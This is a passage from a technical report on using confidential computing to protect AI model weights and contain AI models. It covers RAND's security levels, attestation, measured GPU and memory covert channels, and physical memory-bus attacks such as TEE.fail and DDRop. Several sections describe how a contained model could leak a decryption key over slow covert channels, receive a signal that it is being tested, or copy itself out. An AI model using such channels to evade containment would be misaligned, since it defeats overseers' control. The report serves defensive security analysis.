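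If a reproducible build is not possible, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the binary with the source, but this takes more skill and gives less certainty. Even matching builds can be compromised, because parties who all use the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised binary. The danger is realistic, since a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showed that developers' tools for Intel SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

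Checking a server's hash only helps users who know which hash to expect. To address this, the operator can publish the hash of every release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Users' software then refuses to connect to any server whose hash is missing from the log. The operator could still release a bad version, but it couldn't send one user to a server running different software without leaving evidence in the log that others could find. Some consumer AI services already publish such logs.

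The hash of a weights file shows which model it is but not whether the model is honest, accurate or safe. A model with a hidden backdoor has a hash as valid as any other. The word "attestation" can hide this distinction, because RAND's guide also uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, which a hardware report does not provide. Forough and colleagues similarly point out that evidence about software is useful only to someone who can interpret the code identity it contains.

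In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the attestation document may not identify the model, because it contains a measurement of the generic loader and the weights arrive later. For a user to know which model is responding, the loader must also hash the weights and include the hash in the evidence.

With that addition, a user can compare hashes to check that the server has loaded the same model file that a laboratory tested. The test results may still not apply if the server uses different instructions, tools or safety filters, so the evidence should cover those too. A matching hash also can't correct a bad test, and a model that behaves well only during testing would have the same hash when it behaves badly later.

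### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the main source for the idea that the most dangerous models should run in TEEs. It draws on interviews with 31 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption in storage and on untrusted networks |
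| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Keys in a key management system; weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, "when available"; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special devices that never release the weights |

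Encryption at the lower security levels does not protect weights in memory from an intruder who controls the host. RAND expects SL4 attackers to know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so at that level it recommends TEEs rather than relying on software or general-purpose hardware for critical protection. The recommendation also applies to SL5, which includes every SL4 measure.

RAND sets three conditions:

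1. The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
2. A key generated and stored only inside the TEE must encrypt the weights.
3. The TEE must run only audited, signed code, specified in advance, that outputs the model's response and nothing else.

Commercial systems have trouble with all three conditions. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. The second condition rules out a cloud provider's key service and effectively requires the third location in the comparison above, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge. A strict reading also rules out NVIDIA's design, in which the key comes from an outside broker. On the third condition, RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other software. Switching on confidential GPU mode is therefore not enough for a company to reach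 SL4.

The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND did not consider the technology ready for production in mid-2024. The agreement between the RAND report and the reference design is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two have people in common. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the RAND report, is chief executive of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

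At SL4, RAND wants hardware, in addition to the TEE, to limit how much data can leave the protected system, for example to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a 1,000-gigabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, the system could send about 400 tokens per second to all its users together, far too few for a popular chat service. The experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were practical.

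For public services at SL5, RAND proposes a device that does not yet exist. It would resemble the hardware security modules banks use to guard their keys, but would hold the entire model. Its hardware would allow only inference and limited fine-tuning, so even signed code could not output the weights.

### What later standards require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft set of requirements for SL5, RAND's top security level. Its writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI laboratories and government specialists and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including new features in AI chips.

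The proposal requires more than today's GPUs offer. The chip should control its own memory protection and verify its own code, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a TEE on the CPU for both. It should protect its processor cores and memory from physical tampering, which commercial threat models still exclude. It should also check the signature on every program it runs, including the small programs that perform individual steps of a model's arithmetic.

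Signing each program is not enough, because an attacker could combine approved operations to send out data, much as in RAND's example of reading one weight at a time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. Firmware could allow operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or developers could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. The draft leaves open whether either method would be practical for training and research.

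The draft also calls for continuous attestation, with logs that reveal any tampering. This would catch some changes after launch that a single check would miss, but it may conflict with the draft's ban on any connection between the protected network and the outside. The verifier that Gu and colleagues examined gets revocation data and reference values from NVIDIA's online services. An isolated site would need its own copies of both and a safe way to keep them current.

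Standards bodies are also adopting the basic idea. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a prototype that analyses sample health data with an encrypted AI model and releases the model's key only after attestation. The European standards body ETSI has set requirements for AI data centres that include confidential computing and the encryption of models and datasets, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The ETSI framework also provides for verifiable records of how developers built and trained a model, which give some of the background that a hash lacks.

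Practice is well behind what these documents describe. Thiergart estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

RAND's report and the SL5 draft both focus mainly on people who want to steal a model. The SL5 draft also treats misaligned models as insider threats that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. It says many of the same defences should work against them, and leaves measures designed specifically for such models to a later version.

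## Side channels and covert channels: information that crosses without permission

Attestation shows which software a server has loaded, and key release keeps the weights off every other machine, but neither limits what information the software leaks while it runs. The second premise of the argument for containment is that every channel across the boundary is known and monitored. Programs on the same server share memory, caches, drivers and power, and each of these can let one program affect how fast another runs. Anyone who can measure these changes in speed can get information across the boundary without a monitor inspecting it.

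### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

Side channels and covert channels often use the same hardware. In a side channel, a program gives off a signal by accident, and an observer has to work out what it means. In a covert channel, the program deliberately sends the signal to a receiver who knows how to decode it.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a side channel that could expose the lawyer's prompt. Before a model processes a prompt, a CPU program called the tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The rule that assigns each piece its place in the table is public, so anyone who can see which places the tokenizer visits can work out the text. Under Intel TDX, the host cannot read the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), but it can find out which parts the CVM is using, down to 64 bytes. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting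 tokenizers, reports that the reconstructed prompts were over 90 per cent similar to the originals. Confidential GPU mode does not help, because the leak happens before the GPU receives anything.

Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind. In its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded to the paper that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak if developers follow Intel's guidelines. Hornetz and colleagues built such a fix, a tokenizer that accesses memory in the same pattern regardless of the text. They found the slowdown acceptable even with Llama 3.2's 128,000-token vocabulary.

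Intel's reply is reasonable when the software inside is working for the customer. In containment, that software may be the adversary, so it can't be relied on to follow the guidelines. A deliberate sender can also choose the strongest signal available, repeat it, and add error-correcting codes. It can send any secret it can read, whereas a side-channel observer has to wait for a secret to pass through leaky code. Covert channels therefore matter more than side channels for containment, and a defence against them has to work without the sender's cooperation.

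The sender needs a receiver, usually on the same machine, and control over something the receiver can measure. An agent that runs its own code has that control, while a model that only produces tokens has little of it, although it can hide messages in its permitted output.

### Two GPUs on one memory controller

Information can pass between GPUs on a shared server through the server's main memory, even when each customer rents a separate GPU. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*.

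When a GPU writes to main memory, the IOMMU, which confines each GPU to its permitted addresses, first translates the address. The request then goes to a memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes for a group of memory chips. The IOMMU stores recent translations and looks up the rest in tables in main memory, so a GPU that writes to many different pages causes many extra lookups. A program run by another customer on a second GPU can detect these lookups by repeatedly reading its own buffer in main memory and timing the reads. The program needs no special privileges and never accesses the first customer's data.

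Song and colleagues ran several control experiments to find the cause. They held the first GPU's transfer rate at 4 gigabytes per second and varied only the amount of memory it wrote to. When the first GPU kept writing to the same small area, the second GPU's reads stayed near their normal speed. When it spread the same traffic over a large area, the median read took 80 nanoseconds longer. The effect disappeared when they switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on.

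On a server with two CPUs, Song and colleagues also compared GPUs that shared a memory controller to GPUs that did not. Activity on the same controller slowed the median read by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for activity on the other controller. This is strong evidence that the leak is in the shared controller. The role of the IOMMU's lookups is less certain, because they inferred it from timing and could switch the IOMMU off on only one of their three machines.

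For the covert channel, a program on one GPU sent a 1 by writing to many pages for a twentieth of a second and a 0 by pausing for the same time. It sent 512 random bits at 20 bits per second without errors. Three later messages at that speed had error rates of 1 to 2 per cent. At 50 bits per second the error rate was 0.5 per cent, and at 100 it was about 9 per cent. The receiver first has to calibrate itself on a few known bits, and an attempt without that step did no better than guessing.

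If *R* is the raw rate and *e* the share of bits that arrive wrong, the highest rate at which the sender can communicate reliably is:

**C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)**

This gives 56 bits per second at a raw rate of 100 bits per second with 9 per cent errors, and 48 bits per second at a raw rate of 50 with 0.5 per cent errors. The noisier setting could therefore carry slightly more, given a good enough error-correcting code.

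In their other two attacks, Song and colleagues observed a language model that took no part in the attack. To save GPU memory, the model had been set up to keep some of its data in main memory, and it wrote there steadily while generating an answer. They could estimate the answer's length from how long the disturbance lasted. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between estimated and actual length was around 0.99, where 1 would mean that the estimates put every answer in the right order by length.

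That figure describes favourable conditions. The researchers set the answer lengths and counted only runs in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. With the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs. When the answer lengths were not set, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

The same signal can reveal that a model has refused a request if its refusals are shorter than its answers. Song and colleagues measured how reliably it does so using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on refusals and on answers, so random guessing scores 0.5.

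| Model | Result of the refusal attack |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Two runs failed; the third did no better than guessing |
| Mistral, 7 billion | No signal, because the model refused only 2 of 22 requests |

Both attacks work only when the server's memory is busy, though the attacker can create that load. They also need requests to arrive one at a time, a couple of seconds apart, which rules out a popular chat service as a target.

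The attack failed when Song and colleagues tried it on a production system, the serving program vLLM with LMCache, which moves the key-value cache to main memory. The attacker scored 0.495 to 0.497 in four configurations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Traffic peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second in one configuration, but it came in short bursts. Tests with artificial traffic found no leak when the average was below about 2 gigabytes per second. Low average traffic may therefore explain the failure, although the systems that did leak ran on different machines.

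An honest server with bursty traffic is therefore probably safe from this attack. The result is little evidence against a covert channel, because a deliberate sender can write to main memory as steadily as needed.

### Would confidential mode stop it?

Song and colleagues report no tests with confidential GPU mode turned on and none between separate virtual machines. They mention confidential computing only in their review of earlier work, as an emerging defence.

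Confidential mode might weaken the channel. It sends data through staging buffers, and Song and colleagues got no signal from ordinary transfers that used similar buffers. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's confidential driver uses its own buffers, each about half a megabyte. If the driver keeps reusing a few of them, the GPU would write to too few pages to cause much disturbance. The rule that keeps GPU programs out of unprotected memory should also block the receiver's program if the receiver's GPU is also in confidential mode.

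However, the receiver can rent an ordinary GPU. The sender may not need a GPU, since Song and colleagues produced the same slowdown with a CPU program that used more memory than the CPU's cache could hold. Code in a CVM can also create this memory traffic. The CPU encrypts the contents, but the requests still go through the shared controller, so confidential mode probably leaves the channel open. Researchers could check this on similar hardware, since Song and colleagues used cards from the same family as the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which NVIDIA lists as supporting confidential mode.

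### Leaks between parts of one GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors, memory and portion of the cache. Two papers from 2026 found hardware or software that the parts still share.

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) studies memory barriers, which are instructions that keep memory operations in the right order. Its authors are a different group from the one that mapped the H100's engines. A Hopper GPU issues barriers whenever it starts a program, and barriers from one part of the GPU slightly slow certain reads in all the others. On an H100, a deliberate sender could pass 1,570 bits per second from one part to another. An observer could also tell which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with about 94 per cent accuracy.

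For one small model that handled a single request at a time, the observer identified the exact number of output tokens in 97.4 per cent of cases. With several requests in a batch, the observer could see their output lengths but could not match them to prompts. Other programs on the GPU added noise, and two busy ones cut the covert channel's capacity to 770 bits per second.

Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test confidential mode because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined it with MIG. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the combination lets several CVMs share a GPU and already addresses cache side channels. Without such a driver, a CVM has the whole GPU to itself.

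Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, tested the GH200, which combines NVIDIA's Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. Its hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory, and the driver moves heavily used pages into the GPU's own memory. All the MIG parts share the same 256 counters. A program in one part can displace a counter used by a program in another, which can detect this because its page does not move when it should. The resulting covert channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 per cent errors.

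A second channel used delays in the driver, which all the tenants also shared. It reached 8,100 bits per second but worked in only about half of the runs. The delays also let an observer identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, again with about 94 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and used it on another's, accuracy dropped to 72 per cent. For one small model, their estimates of the number of tokens processed were off by 4.6 on average.

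The isolation that failed here was weaker than a CVM's. The tenants ran in containers that shared a driver, and NVIDIA's software for giving each tenant its own driver does not support Arm CPUs such as Grace. The set-up did not use confidential mode, which Grace does not support. The driver channel would not carry over directly to CVMs, because each CVM runs its own driver. However, if several CVMs shared a future GPU, they could still have counters in common.

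NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the findings a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack does not need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the side channel is coarse, since it mostly reveals lengths and model names, but the covert channel can carry any message exactly.

The NVLink connections between GPUs also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) describes two covert channels and three side-channel attacks, one of them between virtual machines, that rely on NVLink delays and activity counters. Encrypting NVLink traffic hides its content but not its timing, much as encrypting the link between CPU and GPU leaves metadata exposed.

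### What a slow channel can carry

The time needed to leak a secret is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate. At 20 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 12.8 seconds. A terabyte of model weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take more than 12,000 years.

The table applies the same calculation to faster channels. It includes a side channel that Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss (2026) used in *TELESCOPE* to read the memory of a CVM under Intel TDX, so slow leaks also occur when confidential computing is on.

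| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory controller (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| CVM memory under TDX (Rauscher and colleagues) | 52.6 | 5 seconds | 4,800 years |
| Memory barriers (Gu, Levine and colleagues) | 1,570 | 0.2 seconds | 160 years |
| Shared counters (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years |

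Slow channels therefore endanger short secrets, such as keys, passwords and the answers to a multiple-choice test. Documents take longer to leak. A contract of 30,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at 20 bits per second and about 28 seconds at 8,500 bits per second.

A short decryption key can expose the weights even though they look safe by this measure. If an accomplice already has the encrypted weights, a hostile program that can read the key needs only 13 seconds to leak it over the slowest of these channels, which exposes the whole model. Changing the key afterwards does not protect the accomplice's copy. A safer design would erase the key as soon as the weights are loaded and never run code written by the model where the key has been.

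Information can also travel inwards. Song and colleagues detected activity in both directions between their two GPUs, although less reliably in one direction. An outsider could use such a channel to send a contained model a password, a short instruction, or a single bit indicating whether it is being tested.

These findings support Lampson's doubt that anyone could identify every channel, and they make the second premise hard to defend as it stands. Intel changed TDX to stop every known attack in which the host runs a CVM one instruction at a time to observe it. *TDXploit* then reported a flaw in the fix that made such attacks more accurate than they had been without the fix. In May 2026, Forough and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet systematically studied how the distinctive memory patterns of language models leak from TEEs.

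Operators can adopt a weaker premise, that any channels they have missed are too slow to leak the secret. The measured rates make this plausible for a large file of weights, but it is almost never true for something as short as a key.

### Countermeasures inside the server

**Restricting measurement.** According to ACM Queue, the hardware enforces confidential mode's ban on performance counters. Asad and Grunseid report that the mode also restricts CUDA's event timers and disables profiling of GPU programs, but they could still read the GPU's global timer, the clock that Song and colleagues used.

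Removing that timer would not be enough either. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured delays by counting memory accesses, and one of the techniques in TDXRay needs no clock. The receiver of a covert message is also usually outside the confidential environment, where none of these restrictions apply.

Placing customers on different memory controllers nearly eliminated the channel that Song and colleagues found. This defence suits containment because it works no matter what the sender does, but it makes servers harder to fill and requires the operator to know which controller each GPU uses. A stricter version gives the contained model a whole server, so no other customers share the hardware. The host can still see which memory pages a CVM uses, so a program inside could easily signal to a dishonest host through its choice of pages.

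Song and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps traffic constant, in which the victim writes to the same 256 mebibytes of memory whatever it is doing. The balanced accuracy of an attacker who retrained against this defence fell from 0.96 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. They did not measure how the extra traffic would affect speed or energy use, and they note that the transfer rate must also stay constant.

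A hostile program would switch such padding off. A GPU server would need something like Lampson's supervisor, outside the workload's control, to hold the program to a fixed pace. Gu, Levine and colleagues suggest masking the signal with random memory barriers issued from another part of the GPU. An operator could issue these barriers without the sender's cooperation, but random noise only lowers the rate at which information leaks.

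### Shielding a whole data centre

Separating programs inside a server does not stop signals from leaving through the air, the power cables or the cooling pipes. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys these physical channels. MIRI is concerned with international agreements on AI, under which inspectors would tap a data centre's network cables to check what its owner runs there. The owner might try to bypass the taps by sending data through one of the physical channels.

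Some channels need only ordinary hardware. According to the survey, researchers have made standard memory chips emit radio signals that carry 300,000 bits per second at close range and 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete. At the higher rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about ten months. Other researchers sent 1,000 bits per second through a power line by varying how hard a CPU worked. Faster channels need planted equipment, such as ultrasonic devices that have sent 17 million bits per second through a steel plate. A contained model can run software but can't easily install such equipment, so the channels that use ordinary hardware matter most for containment.

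MIRI bases its defences on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits the capacity *C* of any channel:

**C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)**

*B* is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and *S/N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A defender can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, or raise the noise with a jammer. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal more than a million times weaker than the noise. Some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but that would be hard to match around AI racks, which need openings for cables, air and water.

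The proposed design puts a sheet-metal enclosure with a jammer inside around each group of eight racks. Filters clean the power cables, and air gaps and vibration mounts stop sound from travelling through solid parts. The cooling water falls through open air in a tank, which breaks the column of water that could carry sound or electrical signals. Inspectors also take random machines apart. If a fraction *p* of the machines has hidden equipment and inspectors open *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

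**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Ten inspections would have a 65 per cent chance of exposing an owner who had altered a tenth of the machines, but only a 10 per cent chance if the owner had altered a hundredth of them. This assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered machine.

MIRI estimates the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the computers. Guards and inspections cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The estimates come from a three-week study, and the author recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the design.

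The design is affordable partly because it tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take over three years, and covert training across several sites would be impractical. The design also relies on deterrence, since an owner who breaks the agreement loses if inspectors detect it even once. A contained model, however, might need to send only one key, which would take a twentieth of a second at that rate, and the risk of being detected afterwards would do little to deter it.

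## Physical access and trust in the hardware makers

Confidential computing removes the host's software and administrators from the trusted computing base, but customers still have to rely on several companies and on everyone who can physically reach the machine. The design mostly assumes that nobody will add a part inside the server's case. A person could do this, but a contained model can't, although it can vary the server's workload.

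| Party | What it could do | What customers have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, as designer and firmware signer | Sign firmware with a flaw or a back door | NVIDIA's own testing, since most of the firmware is closed |
| NVIDIA's factory | Keep copies of the chips' secret keys and sign false reports | NVIDIA's word that it destroys the copies |
| NVIDIA's certificate and attestation services | Approve a false GPU or reject a genuine one | NVIDIA's honesty and its security against intruders |
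| Intel or AMD | All of the above, for the CPU | The same kinds of assurance |
| Server builders and shippers | Fit a hidden device or an altered memory module | Checks on arrival |
| Anyone who can open the server | Fit such a device later | Locks, guards and vetting |

According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), after NVIDIA fuses the secret key into a chip, it keeps only the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the secret one. Customers cannot check that it does so. They can verify attestation reports on their own premises instead of using NVIDIA's online service, but Nertney warns that their revocation data may then be out of date.

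A chip maker has little reason to attack all its customers. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) calls it fairly safe to assume that none would, but adds that customers cannot completely ignore the risk. A single false signature, made for one target under a government order, would be much harder to notice than a general back door.

The last row of the table involves an odd division of trust, because in most clouds one company both owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that the design treats this company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but as trusted when it hosts the physical machine. An administrator who logs in to the server therefore counts as a possible attacker, but the design relies on the same company's staff not to tamper with the wiring of a running machine.

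### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed in *TEE.fail* how cheaply someone could break that assumption. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the traffic. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and the interposer worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

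The CPU encrypts everything it sends to memory, so the recordings contain no readable data. But the encryption is deterministic: the same data written to the same address always looks the same. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer sees two patterns and can tell when one repeats. Once the observer learns what a pattern stands for, they can recognize that value wherever the pattern appears at that address.

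Software that signs documents is especially vulnerable. It prepares a small table of values, then uses successive pieces of its secret key to pick entries from the table. By matching the encrypted entries from a single signing, Chuang and colleagues could tell which ones the software had picked and so work out the key.

On fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status, the researchers extracted the key that Intel certifies for attestation. They could use it to sign reports that a program was running under Intel TDX when it had no protection. On AMD machines, they extracted only a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD's newest processors hide a CVM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus.

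Chuang and colleagues did not need to extract any key from an NVIDIA GPU, because they could borrow a genuine report. In outline, the deception works like this:

1. A customer asks a server for proof that it is running approved software on a protected GPU, and sends a fresh random number.
2. The attacker's unprotected server uses the stolen Intel key to sign a false CPU report.
3. The attacker passes the random number to a genuine NVIDIA GPU in another computer and obtains a genuine report.
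4. The customer finds both reports valid and sends the secret data.

The random number proves that the GPU's report is recent, but not which CVM requested it. The CPU's report ordinarily attests to the software that made the request, so *C8s* (2026), a paper on protected containers, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor". If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, nothing ties the GPU's report to the machine that presents it. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both of which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without a trusted execution environment (TEE).

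A thief can steal a secret by physically attacking a server other than the one that holds it. Someone who has copied a laboratory's encrypted weights could buy an Intel server, extract its attestation key at home, and send a forged report to the laboratory's key service. If the service accepts any genuine Intel machine with the right measurements, it will release the decryption key. The laboratory can then no longer assume that the model runs only inside the protected environment, even though nobody has entered its building.

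Two related attacks from the same autumn worked only on older DDR4 memory. WireTap extracted a signing key from Intel SGX in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. According to Keysight (2025), Battering RAM used a device costing under $50 to redirect memory addresses, which let it read and change SGX memory and falsify AMD's attestation.

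### DDRop

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, and its second-hand equipment could keep up only if the attacker slowed the memory down. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device that interferes with DDR5 memory running at full speed. Its parts cost $159, and someone can install it in minutes. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read it.

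The device drops selected writes to memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the CPU accepts it as the new data. The encrypted link between the CVM and the GPU has a counter that detects this kind of attack, but Intel and AMD left such a counter out of main memory encryption so that they could protect the large amounts of memory that cloud servers use.

By dropping writes while TDX sets up its tables of memory addresses, De Meulemeester and colleagues gained access to any location in memory. They used it in two ways:

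- **Reading a victim's CVM.** They changed a setting that normally stops the hypervisor from inspecting the CVM. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, so five independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. They then copied the memory in readable form and restored the setting, leaving the victim with a clean attestation status.
- **Disguising their own CVM.** They overwrote the measurement of a CVM containing software of their choice with that of an approved one. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

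TDX has a stronger, optional memory mode that prevents the first attack but not the second. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Neither attack touches the GPU's own memory, which is inside the chip package. But an attacker who can read the CVM's memory can get the keys to the encrypted GPU link, which the driver holds there. The attacker can also read the lawyer's contract as it passes through that memory on its way to the model.

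### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

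Whether a vendor repairs a flaw depends on whether its threat model covers the attack, as another attack shows. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which breaks AMD's protection through software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that a malicious host can skip two steps in the boot firmware that should lock the routing of memory traffic. The host can then read a CVM's memory and forge its attestation report. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD accepted the flaw as its own and issued firmware updates, though a forged report harms the customer just as much when the attack is out of scope.

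NVIDIA's position is harder to defend. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks from the threat model, and they say NVIDIA aims to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. But they leave protecting the CVM's memory to the CPU makers, who exclude interposers from their own threat models. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, could reasonably expect a protection that neither NVIDIA nor the CPU makers provide.

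### Repairs and substitutes

A proper fix needs new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing CPUs through an update. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, which defeats TEE.fail's pattern matching, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte.

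*SecDDR* (2022) proposed giving memory modules their own keys and certificates, so that the CPU could check each module's identity and detect replayed data. Users would then also have to trust the memory manufacturer, or whoever issues the certificates. AMD has announced tamper-resistant chips with sensors bonded to the back of the silicon, but TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes them as chips for uses such as defence and industrial systems, not as server CPUs. AMD does not expect samples until the second half of 2027.

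Customers can check whose machine they are using. Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware repair and proposes in *TEE Anchor* that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every CPU it owns. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation report and then looks for a certificate with the same identifier. An attacker who extracts the key from their own machine can still forge reports, but Intel's certificate ties that key to the attacker's CPU, for which the organisation has signed no certificate.

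| Method | Hardware covered | How it identifies the owner |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD SEV-SNP | A signing key tied to a registered cloud company |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Intel SGX and TDX | A certificate from the machine's owner |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | CPUs combined with a TPM, a separate security component | A cloud company's certificate for the TPM |
| TEE Anchor | Intel, AMD and Arm | A certificate from any organisation that manages the machine |

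In Sakurai's tests on Intel systems, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The Arm test used an emulator because no suitable hardware was available. A certificate of this kind shows who registered a machine but not where it is now. A stolen server's certificate stays valid until the owner revokes it. Sakurai also leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, including through a compromised supply chain.

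### A customer, a laboratory and a state

For a cloud customer, the makers' reply is partly reasonable. Most intruders attack over a network, and it is hard to fit an interposer unnoticed in a guarded data centre. The primer on SEV-SNP even argues that the recent attacks confirm the decision to leave physical attacks outside the threat model. But vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention contractors, tampering during shipment, and government-compelled access. Confidential computing does not protect customers from physical attacks by any of these routes.

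A customer can also end up on the wrong machine even when no key has been stolen. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation to the usual encryption of internet connections, a combination called attested TLS. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's evidence while the client encrypted its data to a malicious server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sakurai suggests that registered CPU identifiers could help with this too. At a minimum, a customer with valuable secrets should ask the provider for such a check and refuse machines that fail it.

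A laboratory that contains its own model in its own building is in a better position because it controls the doors, chooses the staff and can inspect servers when they arrive. It can also program its key service to release the weights only to CPUs on its own list, which prevents a thief from getting them released to a server at home. This laboratory can accept hardware whose threat model excludes physical attacks, as long as it treats physical security as part of the containment system. It still has to worry about spies among its staff, which is why RAND's conditions for protecting the most dangerous models include a TEE that withstands physical attack. Current hardware does not meet that condition, so the laboratory has to compensate with two-person rules and sealed racks.

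The reply fails completely for a state that wants to check what a rival runs in its data centre. The suspected cheat owns the building, has unlimited time at the machines, and can spend far more than $159. It could present reports for an innocent workload while running a forbidden one. Ownership certificates do not help, because the rival would be vouching for its own machines. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about a model and the operations performed on it, relies on Intel TDX and the H100 and explicitly excludes attacks that use memory interposers or swapped GPUs.

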